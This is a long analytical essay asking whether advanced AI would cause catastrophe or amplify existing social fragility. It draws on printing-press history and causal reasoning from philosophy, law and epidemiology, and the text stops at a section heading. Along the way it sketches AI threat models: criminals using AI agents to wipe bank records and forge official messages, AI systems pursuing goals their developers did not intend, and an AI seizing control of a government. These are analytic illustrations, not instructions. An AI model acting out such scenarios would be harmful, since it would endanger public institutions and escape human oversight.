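# Is advanced AI a cause of catastrophe or an amplifier of existing fragility?

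## The question and why print is the comparison

Writers on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what part the technology would play in a disaster. Some treat AI as the cause, much as an asteroid would be. Others expect AI to worsen weaknesses that states, markets and shared systems already have, so that it would harm a badly run country far more than a well-run one. Historians and economists have a similar, older argument about how much of the Reformation, the religious wars and the witch hunts of early modern Europe to attribute to the printing press. People who write about AI often cite that history, usually without mentioning the dispute over print's role.

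### One disaster, told twice

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang uses AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision) to attack a country's banks. Within a week the agents break into the payment system and wipe account records. They also send millions of people a forged message, in the voice of the central bank's governor, saying that their deposits are gone. Savers rush to the banks. Shops that cannot take payment close, food runs short and riots follow. The army splits over whose orders to obey, and by the end of the year the country is in a civil war that kills hundreds of thousands of people.

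On one account, AI caused this. The agents found flaws that no human expert knew about and exploited them faster than any bank could repair them, and the forgeries would have fooled anybody. On this account, the gang also attacked a well-run neighbouring country that week, and it collapsed in the same way.

On the other account, AI made the country's existing weaknesses worse. The banks had put off repairing known flaws for ten years. The central bank had lied about an earlier failure, so people believed the forged message and not the governor's denial. Both main parties had spent years telling their supporters that the courts and the army belonged to the other side. The neighbouring country faced the same agents in the same week, but it restored its records from backups and lost two days of card payments.

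A reporter watching the queues outside the banks could not tell which account was true. The accounts differ in what happens to the neighbour. If the neighbour falls too, AI is an independent cause, which raises the risk about as much in a sound society as in a fragile one. If the neighbour recovers, AI is an amplifier, which raises the risk mainly or only where fragility already exists, meaning a tendency to fail under shocks that a sound society would absorb. The remedies also differ, since backups and a trustworthy central bank would have saved the country in the second account but done little for it in the first.

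Each telling is a threat model, an explicit, step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. The term comes from computer security, where engineers write down who might attack a system, through which weakness and to what effect. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort AI threats by what is mainly responsible for the harm: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, or the way AI interacts with large social systems when nobody intends harm. They expect most real cases to mix these, as the bank story does. They also list "risk amplifiers", conditions that make AI more dangerous, such as races between developers, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. The dispute here is about the reverse effect, where AI makes defects in its surroundings more dangerous.

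A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger that is very hard or impossible to reverse. Some researchers set a higher threshold. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. The civil war in the bank story would meet neither threshold, though it would wreck the society it happened in.

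In late 2026, AI systems write and run software, and they can work in teams on projects with many steps. In one demonstration that the newsletter AI as Normal Technology examines, Google had a few dozen AI subagents build an operating system for about $900 in usage fees. Google said the job took a single prompt, but that prompt ran to many thousands of lines, so it is unclear how much effort people put into preparing it.

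### From Gutenberg to the Thirty Years' War

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. By 1500, European presses had produced some 20 million books, according to Curiosity Wiki's *The AI-Gutenberg Parallel*. In 1517 Martin Luther, a German friar and theologian, attacked the Church's sale of indulgences, which promised buyers relief from punishment for sin. Printers spread his attack quickly (van der Crabben, 2026, *AP European History Unit 2*), and over more than a century Western Christendom lost its religious unity.

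Several episodes of mass violence occurred in that period. In the German Peasants' War, rebels across the southern and central German lands rose against their lords, many citing scripture to support their demands. The French Wars of Religion set Catholics against Protestants for more than three decades. The Thirty Years' War began with a Protestant revolt in Bohemia, drew in most of the continent's powers and ended with the Peace of Westphalia. Courts in much of Europe also tried and executed people for witchcraft, most intensely in the two centuries after 1500.

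| Event | Dates | Start, in years after 1450 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witch trials | about 1500–1700 | 50 | tens of thousands |
| Luther's challenge to indulgences | 1517 | 67 | – |
| German Peasants' War | 1524–1525 | 74 | tens of thousands |
| French Wars of Religion | 1562–1598 | 112 | about 3 million |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 168 | about 8 million |

The death toll for France comes from Curiosity Wiki's *The Printing Press* and the one for the Thirty Years' War from its companion page. Both pages are anonymous and cite no sources, so the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Even 8 million deaths, in a world of roughly half a billion people, would be under 2 percent of humanity. The wars were catastrophes for the societies that fought them but fell far below the global threshold that Grey and Segerie use.

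The time between the press and these wars matters more than their death tolls. The French wars began more than a century after Gutenberg's press, and the Thirty Years' War more than a century and a half after it. Dynastic quarrels, taxes and harvests had ample time to contribute, so the order of events alone doesn't show what caused the wars.

### Hammond's argument

Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) makes the most developed case for predicting AI's future from the history of print. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, republished the three-part essay from Hammond's newsletter. "Leviathan" is Thomas Hobbes's name for a sovereign strong enough to keep its subjects from fighting one another.

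Hammond begins by imagining that everyone suddenly had cheap glasses that saw through walls and clothes. Nobody would have broken into a house, but a society built on the assumption that people see only visible light would no longer fit its circumstances. People could change their norms about privacy, line their walls with lead, or set up a state powerful enough to inspect everybody's glasses. Hammond compares AI to the glasses because it extracts information from data that used to be opaque, such as a person's gait or the sound of typing, and gives many people that power at once.

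The historical case is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. Hammond accepts that it had many immediate causes, but calls the larger story one of disruptive technological change. The press was two centuries old by then, but in Hammond's account its output was taking off when the war came. Cheap print exposed people to rival political loyalties and made them aware of neighbours who thought differently. When Parliament's control of the press all but collapsed in 1643, religious radicals could find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament was contesting the authority of the Crown. These conflicts escalated on several fronts and ended in mass violence and the execution of the king.

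Dating the effect from the sharp rise in output is a sensible way to deal with the long gap. But it makes the thesis hard to test, because print output rose sharply several times and a historian can usually find one of those rises near a war. The collapse of press control in 1643 came after the fighting had started, so it may be as much a result of the breakdown as a cause of it.

The second part supplies a mechanism. Institutions take shape around transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding other people, striking bargains and checking that the other side keeps them. Information technology changes those costs. Hammond argues that around the time of the printing revolution, Europe's fragmented kingdoms and principalities began to consolidate into states with standing armies and professional tax collectors. Each new state threatened its neighbours, which pushed them to consolidate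 too, and decades of war followed before Westphalia stabilised the new order. AI will shift the same costs again, probably further than the internet did. It will also spread faster through private firms than through governments, which face constitutional limits on monitoring people. Hammond therefore expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the societies they govern.

The third part concludes that the "null hypothesis", the assumption to hold until evidence overturns it, should be that AI in wide circulation will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. Hammond then describes a scenario for the United States up to the 2040s. Regulators lose track of the economy, AI-assisted lawsuits swamp the courts, tax audits collapse, and people who can afford it buy security, schooling and arbitration privately. By the end, only scattered small jurisdictions, some flourishing more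 than others, keep the country from being a failed state. In one of them, a laboratory is about to switch on a machine far more intelligent than any human, and no remaining authority could stop it. Hammond therefore argues that the order in which AI risks arrive matters, because early damage could destroy the institutions needed to handle a later, deadlier stage.

Hammond's forecast mostly fits the bank story in which AI is an amplifier, although its most quotable line makes AI sound like an independent cause. The essay's account of the English Civil War is closer to the story in which AI is the cause, since it treats technology as the main driver and politics as the detail. Elsewhere, though, Hammond denies that information technology is inherently destabilising and blames institutions that cannot keep pace with it. In the essay's own example, China tightened its controls after seeing the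 internet help to topple governments in the Arab Spring, while weaker states went into crisis. The American breakdown depends on the assumption that the government barely changes, and in the same scenario high-trust countries reform their civil services and cope.

Hammond has since developed the political half of the argument. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, could push a free society towards either of two failures. The state might become despotic through surveillance, or it might fade away as private actors with powerful AI weaken its legitimacy.

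### What others take from the same history

Other writers also start from the printing press but give quite different advice. The historian Yuval Noah Harari uses the witch trials to attack the idea that more information drives out error. Printing helped spread delusions about a vast Satanic conspiracy, and Harari calls the witch hunts "a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information", in a passage that *AI futures* (2026) quotes. Taken alone, that sentence identifies bad information as the cause, but in an interview with the podcast The News Agents, Harari locates the remedy in trustworthy institutions, since people mostly learn facts by relying on professional bodies to check them. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* counts the Reformation among the secondary effects of print and infers that governments should oversee AI's effects on society and worry less about the technology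 itself.

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen concedes the Wars of Religion and the bloody seventeenth century but would still take the printing press "in a heartbeat". Cowen reasons that because nobody in Gutenberg's day foresaw what print would bring, nobody today can foresee what AI will bring, and societies should go ahead. Cowen calls it a moot point whether one can blame the press for the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. That may be so when the choice is only whether to have the technology, but anyone who has already decided to go ahead and wants fewer wars this time needs to know what the press contributed to the earlier ones.

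Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* cites Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who denounced the printing press to the Doge of Venice in the early 1470s, and concludes from such cases that opponents of a new technology rarely win. People have therefore used the same history to argue for rebuilding institutions, for regulating effects, for pressing on and for expecting protest to fail. This fits the diagnosis in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) that prominent debates about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technological change has worked and will work, and only secondarily about the machines.

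### The inference and its weak joint

Stripped of detail, the argument from print runs as follows.

1. Print led to upheaval.
2. AI resembles print.
3. So AI will lead to upheaval.

*AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) points out that a comparison with print could concern the scale at which texts spread, the challenge to established authorities on knowledge, or the speed of cultural change, and that each carries a different lesson for policy. The comparison therefore has to rest on the right resemblance. AI also differs from print in obvious ways. Harari notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. The historian Ada Palmer, quoted in Raven's *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, doubts that AI is a revolution of its own. She sees the computer as the counterpart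 of the press, and generative AI as one of the computer's later products, as the newspaper was of print. On that view, the upheaval, if there is one, began decades ago.

The conclusion follows only if AI shares with print whatever made print lead to upheaval, and nobody can check this without first knowing what that was. The argument therefore depends mostly on its premise about print, where the phrase "led to" is loose enough to fit both bank stories. If print was an independent cause, the argument implies a risk to every country that adopts AI. If print amplified the fragility of a divided Church and weak kingdoms, the risk is to countries in a comparable state, and we can infer little about the rest.

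Scholars dispute that premise. The best-known quarrel is between Elizabeth Eisenstein, who treated the press as an agent of change in its own right, and Adrian Johns, who attributed its supposed powers to the people who used it. Recent writing on AI has returned to the question. Qadri and colleagues separate what a mechanism makes unavoidable from what depends on institutions and choices. They argue that print made the capacity to produce thousands of identical copies unavoidable, but not the break-up of the Church, which also required vernacular translation movements and local princes willing to protect reformers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls inventions catalysts rather than autonomous movers of history, but allows that some transformations could not have happened without them. Jedlička says only that print is "plausibly implicated" in the Thirty Years'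 War, and does not test the claim.

The book historian Sonja Drimmer puts it more bluntly in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* (2025), arguing that printed sheets do nothing by themselves. They needed paper mills, roads and waterways, buyers, and people who had already learned to read from something other than print. Drimmer is objecting to the optimistic claim in the title, but the objection applies equally to the pessimistic version. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* tells one episode as a triumph of print. Anne Boleyn gave Henry VIII a book by the reformer William Tyndale which argued that kings, not popes, had authority over their own realms, and within a few years Henry had broken with Rome. But Henry also wanted an annulment that the pope would not grant, and he could have read the same argument in a handwritten copy.

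## What it means to cause, to trigger and to amplify

In both accounts of the bank collapse, the country would have avoided a civil war that year if the gang had had no AI agents. So in the ordinary sense, AI caused the war in both. The accounts differ on how much AI's effect depended on the state of the country. Philosophers, lawyers and epidemiologists (who study what makes populations ill) have worked out most of the distinctions needed to state this difference exactly.

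A cause makes a difference to whether its effect happens. David Hume wrote of cause and effect in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*). *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a specific case of disease as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which the disease would not have occurred, or would have occurred only later, if everything else had stayed the same. By the same reasoning, if the printing press brought forward by fifty years a split in the Church that was coming anyway, it still caused the split to happen when it did.

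It also matters whether a causal claim is about a single case or a general pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* distinguishes how Barack Obama's exercise affects his weight from how exercise affects weight in general. Historians of print mostly argue about single cases, such as the Reformation. Anyone forecasting what AI will do needs a general claim, so the argument from print has to generalize from those cases.

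### Causes and background conditions

Difference-making is too broad a test for causes. Luther's pamphlets needed paper, roads and people who could read, just as a fire needs oxygen, but few people would call oxygen a cause of a fire. Courts face this problem when they decide who pays for an accident. The standard treatment is *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Lipton's *Causation Outside the Law* explains that Hart and Honoré divide the factors an effect needed into causes and "mere conditions". They claim that this division is often a matter of fact, which courts take over from everyday speech, rather than a matter of legal policy.

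Hart and Honoré found two principles behind the division. People tend to pick out as the cause either a departure from the usual course of things or somebody's free and deliberate choice. They tend not to look for earlier causes once they reach either one. If a roof falls in because a person weakened it, people trace the collapse to that person and are reluctant to look further. Summers argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that recent experiments in psychology support both principles.

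What counts as abnormal depends on the comparison, though. If we compare the country in the bank story with its own past, the AI agents are abnormal, because the unrepaired flaws and the distrust had been there for years. But the agents also attacked the neighbour that recovered, so if we compare the two countries, the abnormal things are the flaws and the distrust. People could therefore agree on every fact and still name different causes. Some of the disagreement over whether AI is "the cause" is probably of this kind. The rest is about what would happen to the neighbour, which we can't settle by choosing a comparison.

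### Mackie's house fire

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie explains what people mean when they call one factor among many the cause. In his example, experts conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short-circuit, the inflammable material nearby and the lack of a suitably placed sprinkler were together enough to start a fire, that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short-circuit, and that no other sufficient combination was present. The short-circuit was not sufficient by itself, because it needed those other conditions, and it was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight.

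Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, the fire happens if and only if (AX or Y), where A is the short-circuit, X is everything else it needed to start a fire, and Y is all the other ways a fire could start. General claims often have the same form. An economist who says that restricting credit causes unemployment means that it does so together with other circumstances, which the economist may be unable to list, and that unemployment can also arise in other ways.

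Print fits the pattern. If A is the press, then X includes the vernacular translations and protective princes that Qadri and colleagues mention, and Y contains any way the Church might have split without printing. Mackie points out that people can know that A causes something without knowing what X and Y contain. Not knowing them is normally harmless, but it is a serious gap in a forecast, because X determines which countries are in danger.

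Mackie adds that every causal claim is relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which the speaker is looking for a difference. If asked why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, a doctor may answer that it was a dose of radiation. If asked why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the doctor needs another answer, perhaps something in his constitution. Similarly, the printing press may explain why the Church split in the sixteenth century and not in the fourteenth, but it cannot explain why one town turned Protestant and another did not if both had equally busy presses.

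In one of Mackie's harder cases, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had refused, the head of their criminal organisation would have sent other members to do it. Smith and Jones clearly caused the crime, although it would have happened without them, so the simple difference-making test fails. A similar problem arises in many stories about the misuse of AI. If the gang in the bank story would otherwise have hired equally good human hackers, AI caused the collapse that happened but did not increase the risk of one, and the added risk is what matters for threat models.

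### Triggers

A trigger is an event that sets off an outcome at a particular time, whatever made the outcome possible. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, contrasts triggering causes with structuring causes, which make a trigger have the effect it does. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. That explains what triggered the opening, but not why someone connected a thermostat to the door, which may have been to let the dog out in warm weather.

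Whether a cause is structuring or triggering depends on the effect in question. Ludwig (1993) observes in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that a structuring cause produces a condition that the later effect needs, and is a triggering cause of that condition. The gang's forged message triggered the run on the banks. The central bank's earlier lie was a structuring cause of the run, because it left savers unwilling to believe the governor's denial, but it had triggered the loss of trust years before. AI could be either kind of cause of such a run, by supplying the forged message or by wearing down, over a decade, the trust that would have made the message harmless.

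A trigger is different from an amplifier. The Protestant revolt in Bohemia triggered the Thirty Years' War. If the German lands were by then so tense that some other incident would have started a similar war within ten years, preventing the revolt would have delayed the war but done little to reduce the risk over a generation. An amplifier raises the risk, at least where fragility exists, and may do so without triggering anything.

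People easily mistake the trigger for the whole cause. Rothman and Greenland use the example of a light switch, which seems to be the only cause of the light because it is usually the last thing to act. The wiring and the bulb are just as necessary, as people notice when the bulb fails. In another of their examples, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice together caused the fracture. By the same reasoning, the long gap between Gutenberg's press and the religious wars does not rule out the press as a cause.

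### Four invented risks

The table shows the difference between an independent cause and an amplifier, using invented yearly risks of catastrophe for four kinds of country. "With AI" means exposure to a particular hazard, such as agents that criminals can use to attack banks.

| | Sound country | Fragile country |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1% | 3% |
| With AI | 2% | 12% |

AI adds 1 percentage point to the risk in a sound country and 9 points in a fragile one, where it quadruples the risk. Because it raises the risk in both, it is a cause in both. An amplifier is a cause whose effect depends heavily on circumstances, so it is a mistake to say that AI would "only" amplify existing weaknesses and not cause a catastrophe.

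The table shows the size of that dependence. A sound country without AI faces a 1% risk. AI alone adds 1 percentage point and fragility alone adds 2, so if the effects were additive, a fragile country with AI would face 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%. It faces 12%, and the extra 8 points are the interaction, the part of the joint effect that exceeds the sum of the separate effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the general formula, which is the risk with both factors, minus the risk with each factor alone, plus the risk with neither. Here that is 12 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 8.

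Whether two hazards amplify each other can depend on how risk is measured, as real data on lung cancer show. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the separate effects would give about 1.5%, so the interaction, or the excess over that sum, is about 3 percentage points. In ratios, the combined effect was smaller than expected. Smoking alone multiplied the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, which would give a factor of more than 50 for both together, but the actual factor was 41.

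VanderWeele and Knol note that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale (differences in percentage points), the multiplicative scale (ratios), or both. Saying that AI and fragility "interact" is therefore not very informative unless we name the scale. For decisions, VanderWeele and Knol recommend the additive scale because it shows the difference in the number of cases. In one of their examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in patients with another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, but a hundred doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology also favours the additive scale.

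Whether we compare risks as ratios or in percentage points can change the verdict on AI. If the risk with both factors were 6% instead of 12%, AI would double the risk in both the sound and the fragile country, and someone comparing ratios would call it an independent cause. But it would add 1 percentage point in the sound country and 3 in the fragile one. Since the worry is about how many catastrophes happen, an independent cause should mean one that adds about the same number of percentage points everywhere. The choice hardly matters for the risks in the table, because AI does more in the fragile country on either scale.

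### The formula

A single line of algebra reproduces the table:

R = b + c·a + d·f + k·a·f

The yearly risk, in percent, is R = b + ca + df + kaf, where a is 1 if the AI hazard is present and 0 if not, and f is the same for fragility. The baseline risk b is 1. The AI hazard alone adds c = 1 percentage point, fragility alone adds d = 2, and their interaction adds another k = 8 when both are present, which gives R = 1 + 1 + 2 + 8 = 12.

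The terms that contain a show that AI adds c + k·f points to the risk. If AI is a pure independent cause, k is 0 and AI adds c points whether or not the country is fragile. If AI is a pure amplifier, c is 0 and AI adds nothing in a sound country. The next table changes only c and k.

| | c | k | AI adds in a sound country | AI adds in a fragile country | Risk with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
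| Invented risks above | 1 | 8 | 1 point | 9 points | 12% |
| Pure independent cause | 1 | 0 | 1 point | 1 point | 4% |
| Pure amplifier | 0 | 8 | 0 points | 8 points | 11% |

The invented case is a mixture, much closer to an amplifier than to an independent cause. Most real threats are probably mixtures too. Evidence from fragile countries alone cannot show where a threat falls between the two, because an independent cause with c = 9 would add the same 9 points there. We also need evidence from sound countries, which is why we have to know what happened to the neighbour to choose between the two accounts of the bank collapse. In principle, k could be negative. If a well-run country had moved all its payments online while its fragile neighbour still used cash, AI agents might do more damage in the well-run one.

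Fragility adds d + k·a points, which is 2 without AI and 10 with it, so fragility amplifies the effect of AI as much as AI amplifies the effect of fragility. The arithmetic doesn't determine which of them to call the amplifier. Grey and Segerie, who use the term "risk amplifiers", and the writers who call AI the amplifier are both describing k. The choice of label mostly depends on which factor a writer takes as given and which they see as new.

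The formula is an accounting method with no theory behind it. With two values for each factor, it will fit any four risks exactly. If fragility comes in degrees, the formula also assumes that AI's effect grows linearly with fragility, but a payment system might absorb every shock up to some point and then fail all at once. The formula also treats AI and fragility as separate, which is wrong if AI itself makes countries fragile.

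### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Without AI, a fragile country's risk would fall from 12% to 3%, so AI accounts for 75% of the risk. If the country had AI but wasn't fragile, its risk would be 2%, so fragility accounts for 83%, and the two shares add up to 158%.

The arithmetic is correct, and a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976 helps show why. Rothman pictured each way of getting a disease as a pie whose slices are "component causes". A complete pie is a sufficient cause, and if any slice is missing, that pie produces no disease. The same cause can be a slice of several pies. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the idea back to Mackie, and each slice is an INUS condition, or something close to it.

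In this model, the invented risks come from four kinds of pie, each of which also has unidentified slices. Pies with neither AI nor fragility account for 1 of the 12 points, pies with AI but not fragility for 1, pies with fragility but not AI for 2, and pies with both for 8. Removing AI therefore prevents 1 + 8 = 9 points, and removing fragility prevents 2 + 8 = 10. Both sums include the same 8 points, because removing either slice leaves a pie that needs both incomplete. Removing both factors prevents 11 points, or 92% of the total, not the 158% obtained by adding their separate shares of 75% and 83%.

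Rothman and Greenland give an almost identical example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. They also describe a real dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because one case of cancer can have many causes, so the sum of the shares has no upper limit. Historians can make the same mistake by concluding that print contributed little to the Reformation because most of it would not have happened without the politics of the German princes.

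The division into four kinds of pie assumes that there is no country that AI would bring down without fragility and that fragility would also bring down without AI. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) shows why this matters with an example of two people. One falls ill if exposed to either of two hazards, and the other only if exposed to both. Either hazard alone makes one person ill, and both together make two people ill. The effects add up, so the measured interaction is zero, even though one person needed both hazards to fall ill. The figures would be the same if each person reacted only to a different hazard. The measured interaction is therefore a net figure, in which cases that need both hazards can be cancelled out by cases where either is enough. The 75% and 83% are unaffected because they are calculated directly from the risks, but a value of k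 near zero would not prove that AI and fragility never work together.

A large share also does not show that a cause is independent. Mackie's example of a necessary cause is the yellow fever virus, without which nobody gets yellow fever. The virus has a share of 100%, yet it causes no disease in a population that is entirely immune. Similarly, AI's share in catastrophes where an AI system seizes control of a government is 100% by definition, but this does not show whether a well-run government would have stopped the seizure.

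### "How much was due to print?"

The geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked a question of this form, about how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argues that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is impossible in principle to say how much each contributed. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the Thirty Years' War was due to print.

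Statisticians usually get round this by asking about differences between cases. They use the analysis of variance to work out how much of the variation in an outcome goes with variation in each factor. Lewontin objects that the answer is "local", because it depends on which combinations exist in the population under study. With the invented risks, two regions can follow the same formula, with the same c and k, and give opposite answers. In a region where every country has AI and half are fragile, the risks are 2% and 12%, and all of the variation goes with fragility. In a region where every country is fragile and half have AI, the risks are 3% and 12%, and all of the variation goes with AI.

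Rothman and Greenland illustrate the point with yellow shanks, a trait that chickens develop only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Like the first farmer, a historian who compares regions that all had presses will find that politics or theology explains all the differences between them. A historian who compares places with and without presses under the same divided Church may find that print explains a great deal.

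Even the average effect of a factor depends on its surroundings. Rothman and Greenland stress that a cause's strength depends on how common its partner causes are in the population. In the invented example, AI adds 5 points of risk on average if half of all countries are fragile, but the same AI adds only 1.8 points if one in ten is. Calling print a powerful cause of upheaval in the sixteenth century is therefore partly a claim about conditions at the time.

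Lewontin would rather study what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of four risks is a small norm of reaction. Lewontin accepts that the analysis of variance shows how causes work when their effects are additive, meaning that each factor makes the same difference at every level of the other. But additivity means that k is 0, which is the definition of a pure independent cause. An estimate of what print did in one place therefore carries over to other places without adjustment only if print was an independent cause, which is the point in dispute. Finding a small interaction in one population is little help, because a narrow range of circumstances tends to hide interactions. Lewontin reproduces data on fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures in which the survival curves of different genetic lines repeatedly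 cross.

Northcott agrees that the analysis of variance is a poor guide to the importance of causes but thinks a better measure of causal strength is available. That seems right when the circumstances are specified. AI adds 9 points in a fragile country and 1 in a sound one, and both figures are good measures of its strength. Likewise, the question of how much the press raised the chance of a revolt in a German town with a weak bishop around 1520 is hard but has an answer. But there may be no single figure for print that holds regardless of circumstances, and anyone applying the lesson directly to AI would need one.

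### Whether some causes deserve more weight

Giving every cause equal weight can seem mistaken. A court convicts an arsonist even though the fire also needed oxygen. Perhaps some causes deserve more weight because they are abnormal, because somebody can control them, or because they are specific to their effects.

Hart and Honoré can fairly reply that once everyone agrees on what is normal, whether a factor departs from it is a matter of fact, but what counts as normal changes over time. AI stands out today because it is new. In thirty years every bank may routinely face hostile AI agents, and when one bank collapses, people will ask what was wrong with that bank, even though the four risks in the table could be exactly the same as they are now. Looking for what is abnormal helps us find what distinguishes a case from the ones around it, but not whether that factor is an independent cause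 or an amplifier.

The same goes for deliberate choice. The gang is to blame in both accounts of the bank collapse, whatever happened to the neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* distinguishes which conditions were causally relevant from the grounds for limiting someone's responsibility, and the amplifier question is entirely about causal relevance.

Control matters because it affects where effort is most useful, though it doesn't change how much risk each factor adds. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, can cause severe intellectual disability. Many people think of it as purely genetic, as Rothman and Greenland point out, but a suitable diet prevents the disability. Doctors concentrate on diet because they can change it, which makes sense whether or not diet is the "real" cause. The same could hold for AI. If governments can strengthen their banks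 more easily than they can keep AI agents away from criminals, they have a reason to start with the banks, even if AI accounts for most of the added risk.

Specificity is the most serious of the three, because it concerns how the effect depends on the cause, not what an observer expects or wants. A radio's power switch controls whether there is any sound, while its tuning dial determines which station plays, so the dial controls the result more precisely. The printing press was more like the switch. It could copy indulgences as readily as attacks on them, so explaining why the revolt was against the Church and not, say, the salt tax requires looking at what Luther wrote and who was willing to act on it. AI agents that follow a gang's orders are like the press, but an AI system that pursued its own goal would be more like the dial, because that goal would shape what kind of catastrophe followed.

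How closely a cause controls the form of an outcome is separate from how much it raises the risk of that outcome, and in which countries. An AI system with its own goals might decide every detail of an attack and still fail against a country with good security and working backups. Its control over the details is therefore not enough reason to assign it a larger share of the causation.

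## What historians say print did

In the 1960s, when the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein began studying the effects of printing, she could not find a book or long article that surveyed them. Her survey, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), took about fifteen years to write. Adrian Johns, her best-known critic, counts it among the most influential arguments of its generation about the history of intellectual life.

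Eisenstein's book is narrower than its reputation suggests. She wrote mainly about people who could already read Latin, in a few parts of Western Europe, during the first two centuries of printing. She left political developments for another book. Someone who blames the press for the Thirty Years' War can use the mechanisms she describes, but she doesn't say whether the press was to blame.

### Dissemination, standardization and fixity

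Eisenstein starts with the spread of print shops to cities across Europe within about two decades, rather than with the invention in Mainz. She uses "printing press" as shorthand for a cluster of changes that included metal type and oil-based ink. Before the book, she described the three effects that matter most here in a long article, *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968).

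The first is dissemination. A hard-working copyist produced about two books a year, while an early printed edition had between 200 and 1,000 copies, so each text reached more readers. Eisenstein was at least as interested in how each reader could now own more texts and notice where they contradicted each other. Printers reissued the maps of Ptolemy, a second-century geographer, as well as world maps from the twelfth century. Sailors' hand-drawn charts were more accurate, but few people had seen them. In Eisenstein's account, the jumble of printed maps encouraged scholars to sort out the contradictions.

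The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin had given print less credit in their 1958 history of the early book trade, *L'Apparition du livre*. They concluded that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories, because printers mostly issued old texts. Eisenstein suggested that the larger supply of old texts helped people to form the new theories. She had also made Harari's point that print spread delusions as well as knowledge, so it is not an objection to her argument. Before 1500, printers issued fifteen editions of mystical writings attributed to an ancient sage called Hermes Trismegistus, and no scholar showed until the early seventeenth century that they dated from the third century AD.

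The second effect, standardization, meant that readers in different places saw the same words and pictures. Eisenstein's neatest evidence is the "wicked Bible" of 1631, which left "not" out of the commandment against adultery. The authorities fined its printers. A scribe could make the same mistake, but not in a whole edition at once. Printers could also circulate errata telling every owner of a book which words to correct.

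The third effect, fixity, means that a text in hundreds of copies is hard to lose or alter. In 1417 the book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of *De rerum natura*, the Roman poet Lucretius's poem on atoms and nature. That manuscript has since disappeared, and the survival of the copy made from it was uncertain until a printed edition came out in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600. Ancient atomism had been rediscovered and forgotten several times before, but it remained known after the 1473 edition.

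Eisenstein thought that fixity affected quarrels too. Earlier generations had repeatedly drawn and erased the lines between orthodox and heretic, or between rival dynasties' claims, but she suggested that print made such lines more lasting. This part of her argument bears most directly on the religious wars, because a schism is harder to heal when each side can look up exactly what the other condemned. Her best example, however, concerns law. In 1237 people were already confused about which charter "Magna Carta" referred to, whereas an English reader in 1533 could look up in a printed table how many kings had confirmed it. The example makes it plausible that print hardened religious divisions, but it isn't evidence that it did.

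### "An agent"

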